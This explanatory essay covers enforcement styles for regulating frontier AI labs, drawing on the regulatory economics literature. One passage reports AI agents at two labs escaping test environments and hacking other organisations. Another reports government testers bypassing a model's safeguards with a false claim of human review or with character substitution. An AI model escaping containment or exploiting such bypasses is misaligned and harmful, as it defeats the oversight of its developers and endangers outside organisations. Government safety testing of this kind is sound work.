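# Adversarial and cooperative relationships between frontier AI labs and their regulators

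## What do "adversarial" and "cooperative" mean in regulation?

A factory inspector who finds a machine without its safety guard can fine the factory, or she can agree with the manager on a date for fitting a guard and return then to check. The fine is an example of adversarial enforcement, which relies on formal demands, penalties and litigation and assumes that firms comply only when a violation costs them more than obeying would. The agreement is an example of cooperative enforcement, which relies on advice, negotiation and time to correct violations, and keeps penalties for firms that abuse this approach. Governments now face this choice with frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

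*Enforcement concepts and styles* (van der Heijden and Batura, 2023), a review of the academic literature, calls the adversarial and cooperative styles deterrence-based and compliance-based enforcement, and traces each to a theory of why people obey rules. According to deterrence theory, people obey because they fear the consequences of disobeying, so a regulator can increase compliance by raising the penalty or the chance of catching violators. Critics object that this leaves all the monitoring to the regulator, which needs a large trained staff to do it, and that officials can correct a violation only after it has happened.

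Regulators began to experiment with softer methods in the 1970s and 1980s. An official working in the cooperative style starts by asking why a firm has not complied. The firm may lack the money, misunderstand the rule, or never have heard of it, and a fine is a poor remedy for any of these. Supporters also expect frequent contact to bring the regulator information that penalties would not. But advice can work too slowly, the public may wonder why officials appear to tolerate a known violation, and friendly contact may lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense.

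Few agencies are purely adversarial or purely cooperative. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) places enforcement styles on a continuum, with "legalistic" towards one end and "accommodative" towards the other. The best-known mixture is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. An inspector cooperates with a firm as long as the firm cooperates, and imposes increasingly heavy sanctions if it does not. Writers on regulation often draw this as an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base and the harshest sanctions at the tip. Scholars and practitioners have praised the idea as pragmatic, but Van der Heijden and Batura caution that there is no firm evidence that it always delivers what it promises.

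### Strictness, style and closeness

People who disagree about "tough" or "soft" regulation may be disagreeing about any of three things that vary separately: the rules themselves, how officials enforce them, and how close those officials are to the firm.

A limit on solvent vapour so low that most paint shops would have to replace their ventilation is a strict rule, but inspectors can enforce it in different ways. An inspector could fine every shop at the first reading above the limit. Or she could give a shop that has already ordered new fans three months to install them, tell the owner how to cut exposure in the meantime, and book a second visit. The limit is the same in both cases, and a shop that misses the deadline still gets the fine. Van der Heijden and Batura describe this as an ordinary choice for front-line officials, who may accept a violation today on condition that the firm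 remedies it by a set date. A rule that asks for very little, such as posting a notice on the wall, can also carry an automatic fine for every violation.

Strictness and style are harder to separate in practice. Carrigan and Harrington define stringency as the degree to which requirements force firms to change what they do, and point out that inspectors help set it through how they apply the rules. If an inspector extends the paint shop's deadline by three months every three months, the limit has in effect gone up. A strict rule therefore stays strict under cooperative enforcement only if inspectors hold firms to their deadlines.

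Closeness is how much contact officials and company staff have, including how often they meet, whether they share offices and whether they move between each other's jobs. It doesn't determine leniency, since an inspector with a desk inside a plant can still fine it, and an official who has never met the manager can still grant extensions. Van der Heijden and Batura list capture as a danger of both cooperative enforcement and deterrence when regulator and firm grow too close, which would make little sense if closeness simply meant leniency. Frontier AI has already produced a dispute about closeness alone, at a US government AI testing centre that had no power to issue fines. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became head of the centre and lost the post after four days. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security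 Reviews* (2026), White House officials had raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the job.

The distinction helps clarify what a lab is asking for when it seeks a "cooperative relationship" with government. It might want weaker rules, more time to meet strict ones, or easier access to officials. Someone can consistently favour a strict law and patient enforcement of it.

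### The information gap

Every regulator knows less about a firm's risks than the firm does, a difference called the information gap. Van der Heijden and Batura report that advocates of self-regulation base their case on this gap, arguing that a firm knows its own conduct, and that of its peers, better than any inspector could.

The gap is small in a paint shop, because the inspector can bring a vapour meter. But a frontier model sits on servers that the lab controls or rents, and the lab decides who may use it. The lab can use a new model for its own research and engineering long before customers see it, and it never has to sell that model. A regulator that looks only at released products would then miss the strongest systems when their makers know least about how they behave. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,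 identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. One is that there are too few controls on what labs do with models internally before release, including training and containment. The report adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models or disclosure of incidents.

Events in 2026 showed that the gap can stay open for months, even on basic facts. In the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, which the companies disclosed. In October the European Commission sent both labs requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and wanted to know whether they had hit any organisation based in the EU.

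Labs do not fully understand their models either. A model can behave in ways that nobody anticipated during development, and a danger that nobody has found is not part of the information gap. But the lab runs the first tests, keeps the training records and watches its own staff use the system, so it will usually see warning signs first. A government can learn about them by demanding documents, testing the model itself, requiring reports, or giving the lab reasons to volunteer the information. Which of these it can use depends on its legal powers.

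### Who deals with frontier labs, and with what powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the most complete set of ordinary regulatory powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's transparency and risk-reduction duties for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information and investigate suspected failures, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, as Stanciuc notes. The Next Web's August 2026 report *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* adds that the Commission may evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. However, the Act has an exemption for research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing, which is when the summer's break-outs happened.

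The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests models by agreement with the labs. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing, in which a government body examines a model before its public release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel any company to share a model and depends on the labs' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that AISI is not a regulator. If its testers judge a model dangerous and the lab disagrees, the lab has no obligation to act.

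Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It too tests by agreement. By May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all signed up, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Some were of versions whose safeguards the developers had reduced so that testers could look for national-security risks. In one case reported by SecureWorld, testers got past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic patched the weaknesses, much as a firm agrees a repair with an inspector, but without the threat of a penalty.

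The centre is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

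CAISSI and AISI are poor examples of cooperative enforcement, though they are often cited as such. Cooperative enforcement keeps penalties in reserve, and neither body can impose any.

The **Commerce Department** does have the power to impose a heavy sanction, through export controls. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The department probably acted through a letter from its Bureau of Industry and Security, which can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model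 before.

It is uncertain how far the power extends. A customer who queries a hosted model never receives its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, and export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the bureau itself has said potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and that a model's future answers do not yet exist. Commerce first eased the order for a list of trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, and lifted it on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export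 restrictions*. A newer rule on remote access, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concerns advanced chips and servers.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave other federal agencies a role. According to a law firm's summary, McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, decide which models count as "covered", and design a voluntary framework for their developers. The order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues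 that the framework is not voluntary in practice, because every lab has seen what happened to Anthropic; two weeks after the export order, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The center is a regular critic of the administration, but the free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also describes the export order as the preclearance regime that the executive order had ruled out. The framework's text would help to settle the argument, but the administration had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

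The Federal Trade Commission has no special authority over AI and cannot require a safety test before release. Its main tool is the Federal Trade Commission Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which could apply to a lab that advertises a safeguard it does not use. It can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing, as it did in September 2025, when it asked OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, xAI and others about chatbots that act as companions.

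**State authorities** have the most direct claim on information about accidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a defined set of serious failures, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which is meant to narrow the information gap. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for a report and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

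Governments also buy what the labs sell, and a customer can hurt a company without showing that it broke any rule. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American company. A lab deciding whether to tell officials about a fault in its model therefore has to consider that other officials may be choosing whether to buy it.

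## When does it pay a company to report a problem?

In the standard economic model, set out in *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998), a firm that cares only about profit complies with a rule if compliance costs no more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a filter costs $30,000, the fine for running without one is $100,000, and inspectors catch one offender in five. Breaking the rule then costs the firm $20,000 on average, so it doesn't install one. The regulator can change this by raising the fine above $150,000 or by catching more offenders.

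Real firms deal with the same agency year after year, so their behaviour now affects how officials treat them later. They also tend to find problems before any inspector does, and must then decide whether to report them.

### Repeated dealings with an agency

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) compares two California firms that faced similar pollution rules. One agreed with its local agency on changes to production, which cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have and cost much less. The other spent years in legal battles over the rule, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency. Scholz put the first firm's cost at perhaps $2 million a year for 100 tons of pollution avoided, and the second's at more than $3 million for 75 tons at best.

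So both the firm and the agency did better by cooperating, but each had a reason to cheat. The firm could exaggerate its reductions and save more money. The agency could accept the voluntary reductions and then still demand the scrubber. Both sides worried about this at the time. The firm reported its progress in formal letters, and the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

Scholz modeled the situation as a game with many rounds. In each round the firm chooses to comply or evade and the agency chooses flexible or strict enforcement, and neither knows the other's choice. Evading can include hiding a problem, so the game also covers a firm's decision not to report one. The payoffs below are a standard illustration, and higher numbers are better.

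| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm 3, agency 3 | Firm 0, agency 5 |
| **Firm evades** | Firm 5, agency 0 | Firm 1, agency 1 |

If the firm and the agency play only once, the firm should evade. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the agency is flexible, and 1 instead of 0 if the agency is strict. The agency should be strict for the same reasons. They each end up with 1 when they could each have had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

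When an agency and a firm deal with each other repeatedly, the agency can encourage compliance by playing tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, then is strict with a firm that evaded in the previous round and flexible with one that complied. Whether this persuades the firm to comply depends on how much weight, *w*, it gives to the next round. If *w* is 0.8, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 8 now.

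A firm that evades for one year and then goes back to complying gains 2 in the first year, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the second year it loses 3, because it complies while the agency is strict and gets 0 instead of 3. After that, its payoffs return to normal. The firm comes out ahead unless 3 × *w* is at least 2, that is, unless *w* is at least two thirds.

Permanent evasion is less tempting, because the firm gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later year, which leaves it worse off whenever *w* is above one half. At these payoffs, the danger is therefore a firm that cheats now and then and accepts its punishment in between. With *w* at 0.8, steady compliance is worth 15 in today's terms, cheating every other year 13.9, and permanent evasion 9. With *w* at 0.6, compliance is worth 7.5, but cheating every other year is worth 7.8. Scholz relies on a result by the political scientist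 Robert Axelrod, who proved that if neither kind of cheating beats steady compliance against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does.

The agency faces the same calculation. If it accepts a firm's voluntary improvements and then enforces the rules to the letter, it gains 2 now and loses 3 when the firm retaliates. With these payoffs, cooperation lasts only if each side values the next round at least two thirds as much as the current one.

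The threshold for *w* depends on the payoffs. If *t* is the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner, *r* from mutual cooperation, *p* from mutual hostility and *s* from cooperating with a partner who cheats, then *w* must be greater than both (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*). The costs in Scholz's California example give a threshold of one half, though he made up two of them for the cases where one side cheats. He estimated that an average industrial company at the time had a *w* of about 0.8, so all but the most hard-pressed firms should have cooperated.

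### What makes the future count for less

Scholz calculates *w* by multiplying how much the firm values future money by how likely it thinks another round is. If a firm values next year's money at 90% of today's but sees only a 70% chance of dealing with an agency that still honours the arrangement, its *w* is 0.63, just too low in the example above.

A firm gains less from behaving well now if it expects a new administration to drop the flexible approach or stop enforcing the rule. A lab that is open this year with the American testing centre, which still has no permanent leader, can't be confident that anyone there will remember its openness next year.

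Financial pressure also reduces *w*. Scholz notes that firms near bankruptcy care little about future rewards, and he expects fewer firms to cooperate when interest rates rise. A race to release a new model could have a similar effect on a healthy company if its managers believe the next few months will decide whether they keep their customers. A race also makes cheating more valuable. If the payoff for evading a flexible agency rises from 5 to 6, the threshold for *w* rises from two thirds to one, and no firm that discounts the future at all will keep complying.

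Slow detection also lowers *w*, because a round lasts as long as the agency takes to find out what the firm did. A firm with a *w* of 0.8 per year has a *w* of 0.64 if the agency needs two years. Scholz linked this to how often inspectors and firms meet. The American workplace safety agency, which had a reputation for strictness, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's dairy inspectorate, which had a more cooperative reputation, had one for every 63.

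Agencies can lower the threshold by treating cooperative firms better. In another of Scholz's examples, letting cooperative firms meet the agency's goals by methods that cost 10% less lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.23. Lower penalties for cooperative firms have almost the same effect. Raising everyone's fine by the same amount doesn't change the threshold, because a firm's choice between cooperation and evasion depends on the difference in how the agency will treat it.

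Better monitoring can backfire for the same reason. If an agency gets better at checking cooperative firms but not evasive ones, the threshold in Scholz's example rises from 0.67 to 0.92, because lighter supervision was part of the reward for cooperating. A lab that volunteers its models for testing gives officials a much clearer view of its faults than a lab that refuses, so its openness leaves it worse off unless it gets something in return.

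An agency can also ask for too much. Scholz describes an agency that uses the resources it saves on cooperative firms to inspect every firm more closely. If all firms eventually cooperate, they all face the strict enforcement that cooperation was supposed to spare them. No single firm can escape by evading, because the agency would concentrate its resources on that firm, but the firms would be better off if they all resisted together.

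### Reporting a known violation

The discussion so far has assumed that the agency learns at the end of each round what the firm did. Often the agency would never find out unless the firm came forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses laws that offer a lower penalty to people who report themselves. A firm that already knows of a violation reports it if the reduced penalty is below the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection. With a fine of 100 and a 40% chance of detection, silence costs 40 on average, so the firm will report if the reduced penalty is 25 but not if it is 60.

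Kaplow and Shavell found two advantages in such an offer. The regulator doesn't have to spend money catching firms that report themselves, and those firms pay a known amount instead of running a risk. The offer doesn't have to weaken deterrence much. If the reduced penalty is 39, a firm that is thinking of breaking the rule faces almost the same expected cost as before. If it is 25, that cost falls by more than a third, so a regulator that offers generous terms to attract reports also weakens deterrence.

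Self-reporting may save less than it seems to. Heyes cites a study of oil spills in American waters, which estimated that preventing the release of one gallon cost $5.50, including $1.52 for extra Coast Guard patrols. Self-reporting would not make the patrols unnecessary, because firms report out of fear of detection. As Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) argue in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, the regulator has to remain ready to carry out its threat.

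A firm can also affect its own chance of detection. American inspectors have to start outside a plant's fence, and Heyes points out that a firm can make itself harder to inspect by buying more land. If a regulator doubles the fine from 100 to 200, but firms respond by hiding their violations better and the chance of detection falls from 40% to 20%, the expected fine for staying silent is still 40 and the regulator gains no reports. Heyes also cites work by Livernois and McKenna showing that higher pollution penalties can increase pollution because they discourage honest reporting.

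A regulator may not notice when firms hide violations, since a firm that hides one looks just like a firm that has none. In 1979, American government auditors checked sources of air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had listed as compliant and, according to Heyes, found that only 3% were.

Even a firm that reports may not report everything. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that firms could confess to minor violations so that officials look less hard for serious ones. A firm that has checked nothing might invent a moderate problem to distract officials from a worse one that it suspects. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) later found, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, that 91.5% of the violations in the EPA's self-reporting cases concerned reporting or record-keeping, against 17% in its ordinary cases. This fits the suggestion that firms confess to minor violations, but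 it does not prove that they do so to avoid scrutiny.

A firm must also count costs that the regulator doesn't control. Its report may reach people it has harmed, who can sue, or prosecutors, who can bring criminal charges. Competitors and customers may read it too. A reduced penalty of 25 doesn't make reporting worthwhile if the report also brings a lawsuit that costs 30. The discount on the fine has to be large enough to cover these costs, or some other protection has to reduce them.

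### Why a firm might prefer not to look

The firm in Kaplow and Shavell's model already knows about its violation, but many firms would have to search for theirs. Occidental Petroleum, an oil and chemicals company, estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four plants in Texas. Firms can't fix problems they haven't found, and searching for them carries its own risk.

In the 1990s, the brewer Coors conducted a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that beer spilled in production was giving off harmful and illegal amounts of ethanol. It disclosed the finding, and the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico write that the department would never have known of the violations without the company's own review.

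An internal review makes a firm easier to catch, because it creates documents that a court can demand and informs employees who could testify or tip off officials. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100, and the regulator would discover the violation 10% of the time if the firm has not looked for it and 40% of the time if it has. The regulator offers a reduced penalty of 25 for reporting.

| What the firm does | Expected penalty |
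|---|---|
| Does not look | 10 |
| Looks, finds the violation and hides it | 40 |
| Looks, finds the violation and reports it | 25 |

A firm that has looked and found a violation will report it, since the penalty is 25 if it reports and 40 if it stays silent. But a firm that has not looked yet faces only 10 if it never looks, so it will not look unless the finding is worth more than 15 to it, for example because it lets the firm prevent an accident or a costly recall. The firm also has to pay for the search. If it thinks there is only a one in five chance of a violation, the extra penalty it expects from looking falls from 15 to 3, but the search costs the same and will probably find nothing.

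The reduced penalty in this example would look like a success, because every firm that found a violation would report it and the regulator couldn't count the firms that chose not to look. Pfaff and colleagues describe a factory that would rather not know whether the scrubber on its smokestack is faulty. The repair might be cheap, and the firm would gladly make it if knowing carried no risk. But the firm doesn't check, so the smokestack keeps polluting. A lab deciding whether to run another safety test on its own model can be in the same position.

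Cutting the reduced penalty below 10 would get firms to look, but a firm could then break the rule on purpose, report itself and pay less than 10. Pfaff and Sanchirico prefer to raise the expected fine for firms that don't look. If the full fine rises from 100 to 250 and the reduced penalty stays at 25, a firm that does not look expects to pay 25, the same as a firm that looks and reports. A firm that hides a known violation now expects to pay 100. Looking is then worthwhile if finding the problem benefits the firm by more than the search costs.

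This has drawbacks as well. Regulators sometimes punish innocent firms by mistake, which Heyes gives as a main reason why legislators and courts resist very high penalties. To set the right fine, officials also need to know how much a search raises the chance of detection. Pfaff and Sanchirico think they could ask industry for statistics, since firms are the ones that complain that audits get them into trouble.

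They also propose a lower fine when the regulator finds an incriminating document, which firms that have looked for problems are more likely to have. Suppose the regulator catches 30% of the violators that have looked and 15% of those that have not. Of the firms it catches, 70% of those that looked have an incriminating document in their files, against 20% of those that did not. The regulator fines a firm one and a third times the harm it caused if it finds such a document, and eight times the harm if it finds none. (The article prints "one-third", but the sums work only with one and a third.) A violator's expected fine then equals the harm it caused whether or not it looked, so looking no longer adds to its expected fines.

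The result is hard to defend in public, because an internal memo proving that a company knew about a danger and did nothing would reduce its fine. Criminal law usually punishes a firm more if it knew. Pfaff and Sanchirico justify the lower fine as a reward for looking for problems, since a search is likely to produce such documents. Another of their proposals avoids this difficulty by adding a penalty only when the firm would have fixed the problem had it known. This punishes ignorance, but officials must work out what the repair would have cost.

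### The enforcement pyramid

In Scholz's tit-for-tat game, the regulator can only be flexible or strict. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid adds several steps in between. An inspector who finds a violation starts by explaining the rule and asking for a correction. If the firm does nothing, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a fine, then prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm complies, the regulator moves back down. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the model as arguably the most influential theory of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

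The intermediate steps make the threat easier to believe. An agency that can only issue advice or close a factory will rarely close one, and its firms know this. Easing penalties matters as much as escalating them. Scholz considers an agency that permanently blacklists any firm with too many violations. This would discourage firms from cheating, but a firm already on the list would have no reason to improve.

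The pyramid also suits a population of firms that differ in how willing they are to comply. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price-control office during the Second World War. Bowles thought about 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always try to break it, and the other 75% would obey as long as they believed the government would punish the 5%. If those figures are right, an agency can be lenient with most firms only because it punishes the few that always try to break the rules.

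Some of the best evidence that escalation works comes from American air-pollution law. The EPA labels serious or repeat offenders "high priority violators" and fines them more heavily. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer modeled how plants decide when to invest in pollution controls, and fitted the model to data on plants and penalties. They estimated that ending the escalation, while holding fines constant, would increase the damage from pollution by 164%. The threat of harsher treatment later gives a plant a reason to fix its first violation, even if the penalty for that violation is small.

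That figure comes from a simulation, since the EPA has never stopped using escalation. It also concerns rules that officials could already check. A plant can move up the pyramid only after an inspector has found something, so we can't infer from the estimate whether escalation would persuade firms to reveal violations that no inspector would find.

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested Ayres and Braithwaite's theory more directly in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), using a survey of Australian businesses that had dealt with the country's competition regulator. They found only limited evidence that tit-for-tat improved behaviour, and little sign that the regulator was practising it, perhaps because regulators find the pyramid harder to follow than to endorse. Firms that officials had treated more restoratively, with an emphasis on dialogue and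 repairing harm, had better attitudes towards the regulator, but this did not clearly lead to better compliance.

Parker had already identified a political reason for this. Ayres and Braithwaite want firms to come to believe in the law, so an official who climbs the pyramid is also telling a firm that it has done wrong. Parker argues in *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006) that this moral message can make modest penalties more effective. It can help a regulator escape the "deterrence trap", where a fine large enough to outweigh a small chance of detection is more than the firm can pay. But the message works only if politicians and the public agree that the offence is serious.

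Australian cartel law lacked that support when Parker studied it. Businesses that had fixed prices felt that the regulator was stigmatising them unfairly, which is likely to make firms less willing to comply in the long run. Large companies that see a regulator as illegitimate are also likely to lobby politicians to weaken it. Parker argues that most regulators will avoid that fight by enforcing the law softly, which makes it ineffective, and calls this the compliance trap. Scholz's game assumes that the payoffs stay the same during play, but in Parker's account a big enough firm can try to change them.

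## Do firms comply better under strict or cooperative enforcement?

Suppose an agency oversees 100 careful factories and 100 careless ones. Without enforcement, a careful factory would break the rules three times a year and a careless one twelve times. The agency fines the careless factories and gives the careful ones friendly advice. The fines cut violations at the careless factories by a third, to eight a year each. A researcher who compares the two groups will still find more than twice as many violations at the fined factories, and may wrongly conclude that fines make firms behave worse.

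Selection bias weakens most studies of enforcement style. Agencies are usually harsher with worse firms, in line with the enforcement pyramid, so strict enforcement can look less effective than it is. The bias also favors cooperation, because a well-run factory is easier to get on with and its managers are more likely to call the inspector reasonable.

Stafford (2011), in *Do 'Carrots' Work?*, studied which American businesses broke hazardous waste rules in 2007. In some of her estimates, businesses that inspectors had visited often over the previous five years were more likely to be in violation. But among businesses with similar histories, those inspected in 2006 were less likely to be. The five-year history probably reflects inspectors returning to sites with past problems, so the recent visit is a better guide to the effect of an inspection.

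### How inspectors treat managers

Researchers can also reduce the problem by measuring whether a firm improved between two inspections. John Braithwaite, who helped devise the enforcement pyramid, and Toni Makkai did this with Australian nursing homes. The federal government took over enforcement of care standards from the states in 1987, and replaced rules about inputs with 31 standards for results in areas such as health care, privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on every standard. They then met the staff to discuss the ratings and agree on what to fix.

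The inspectors rated 410 homes and went back to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. Total scores could range from 0 to 31. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) reports that the scores were reliable, with separate inspectors agreeing closely when they rated the same 50 homes.

In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai found that nursing homes' compliance improved after visits in which managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. The selection problem arises here too, because inspectors were more distrustful and intervened more in homes that seemed at risk of slipping into poor care. Measuring improvement rather than the level of compliance removes much of that difference between homes, but not all of it. For example, a home that had just hired an able manager might both impress the inspectors and go on to improve.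 Braithwaite and Makkai took the result as support for the enforcement pyramid's approach.

Their later article examined six aspects of what managers meant by fair treatment, including whether inspectors were consistent and unbiased, whether they respected managers' rights, and whether a home could get a mistake corrected. Only one was associated with improvement, the manager's sense of having had some control over the process, for example because inspectors took account of what she told them. However, managers answered these questions after the second inspection, so those whose ratings had gone up may have remembered the process more favorably.

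*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* found that fear of punishment explained little about whether nursing homes complied with regulations. Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 nursing home chief executives. Those who thought the government was likely to detect a violation complied somewhat better, but executives' beliefs about how likely or severe the punishment would be made no difference. The standard economic model predicts that both detection and punishment should matter. Penalties ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of all federal funding or of the home's licence.

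Penalties can also hurt the wrong people. The head of a nursing-home trade association in one American state, whom Makkai and Braithwaite quote, said that an owner who resented a fine would take the money from food or medical supplies and blame the bureaucrats. He had an obvious interest in making fines look bad, but the difficulty is real, because a fined organisation can pass the cost on to whoever has the least power to object.

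In a 2003 study, Peter May and Robert Wood compared formal, more threatening building inspectors in Washington State with facilitative, more helpful ones. Neither style predicted how well homebuilders said they followed the building code, according to *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, a Utrecht University review by Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues. Builders who knew the code reported better compliance, as did those who had built more homes in the past two years. Total years in the trade made no difference.

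A builder who doesn't know a rule can't report having broken it, so the survey probably overstates compliance among the least informed builders. If so, knowledge matters even more than May and Wood's figures suggest. Their result also suggests that a gentle manner may not be enough, since an inspector can be helpful without teaching the builder anything, while a stern one can explain the code very clearly.

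### Advice and penalties in pollution control

Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, asked whether a friendlier regulator makes firms more willing to look for their own violations. They surveyed the 1,003 American chemical plants with Clean Water Act permits to discharge waste into rivers and other surface water, and got complete answers from 215. They counted how many times a year each plant audited its own compliance with the wastewater rules. The median plant did this once, and a few did it every week.

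They scored each plant's relationship with its regulator from 0 to 7, with one point for each of these features:

- The plant called the relationship generally cooperative.
- It thought its treatment was always fair.
- It usually dealt with the same official.
- It had not asked that official's supervisor to settle a disagreement.
- It had not asked an elected politician for help.
- It dealt mainly with the state and not the federal agency.
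- It would always let inspectors in unannounced.

By the estimates that Earnhart and Glicksman trust most, each extra point went with about a quarter more audits.

This evidence favors cooperation but covers a narrow range of relationships. About 97% of the plants called their relationship cooperative, and only 2% scored three or lower, so the study mostly compares friendly relationships with very friendly ones and provides little evidence about hostile ones. Several of the seven points also depend on the plant's own conduct. A well-run plant may have fewer disputes to take to a supervisor, so good compliance may lead to a cooperative relationship. Earnhart and Glicksman ran statistical tests for this reverse influence and found no sign of it, although such tests can miss a real effect in a sample of 215.

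Audits are an imperfect but reasonable stand-in for compliance, since Earnhart and Donna Harrington had found in separate work that plants that audit more stay closer to their discharge limits. Federal inspections were associated with fewer audits, and Earnhart and Glicksman suggest that plants may see federal inspectors as heavy-handed. But there was only about one such inspection a year for every 24 plants, and federal inspectors may have chosen plants that were already in trouble. Some estimates linked formal enforcement actions to more audits, so a plant can apparently have good relations with officials who sometimes penalise it.

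An earlier article from the same survey, Glicksman and Earnhart (2007), *Depiction of the Regulator-Regulated Entity Relationship in the Chemical Industry*, showed that these features were only loosely related. For instance, whether a plant dealt with a single official was almost no help in predicting whether it would let inspectors in unannounced. "Cooperative" seems to cover several separate things, so findings about one may not apply to the others.

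Stafford studied whether "compliance assistance", the US Environmental Protection Agency's term for advisory visits, guides and workshops, reduces violations of hazardous-waste rules. The agency listed this assistance first among its methods in 2003, under President George W. Bush, and President Obama's proposed budget for 2012 removed its separate funding. Neither administration appears to have based its decision on an evaluation.

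Her data covered almost 350,000 businesses that produce hazardous waste. Officials know about violations only where they have inspected, and in a given year they inspected 30% of the largest producers but fewer than 2% of the smallest. She therefore jointly estimated which businesses inspectors chose to visit and which were in violation. To separate the two, she used changes in each state's total number of inspections, which alter a business's chance of a visit but which its managers are unlikely to know about.

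Both advice and inspections reduced violations. Two extra advisory visits for every 1,000 regulated sites in a region lowered a typical business's chance of being in violation by 0.7 percentage points, from about 8%. Eighteen extra inspections for every 1,000 hazardous-waste sites in a state lowered it by about 1.5 points. The two rates can't be compared directly because they have different bases. The advice rate counts every kind of site that the agency regulates, across a region of several states, so two visits per 1,000 can mean many visits. Stafford says only that the effects are roughly similar in size.

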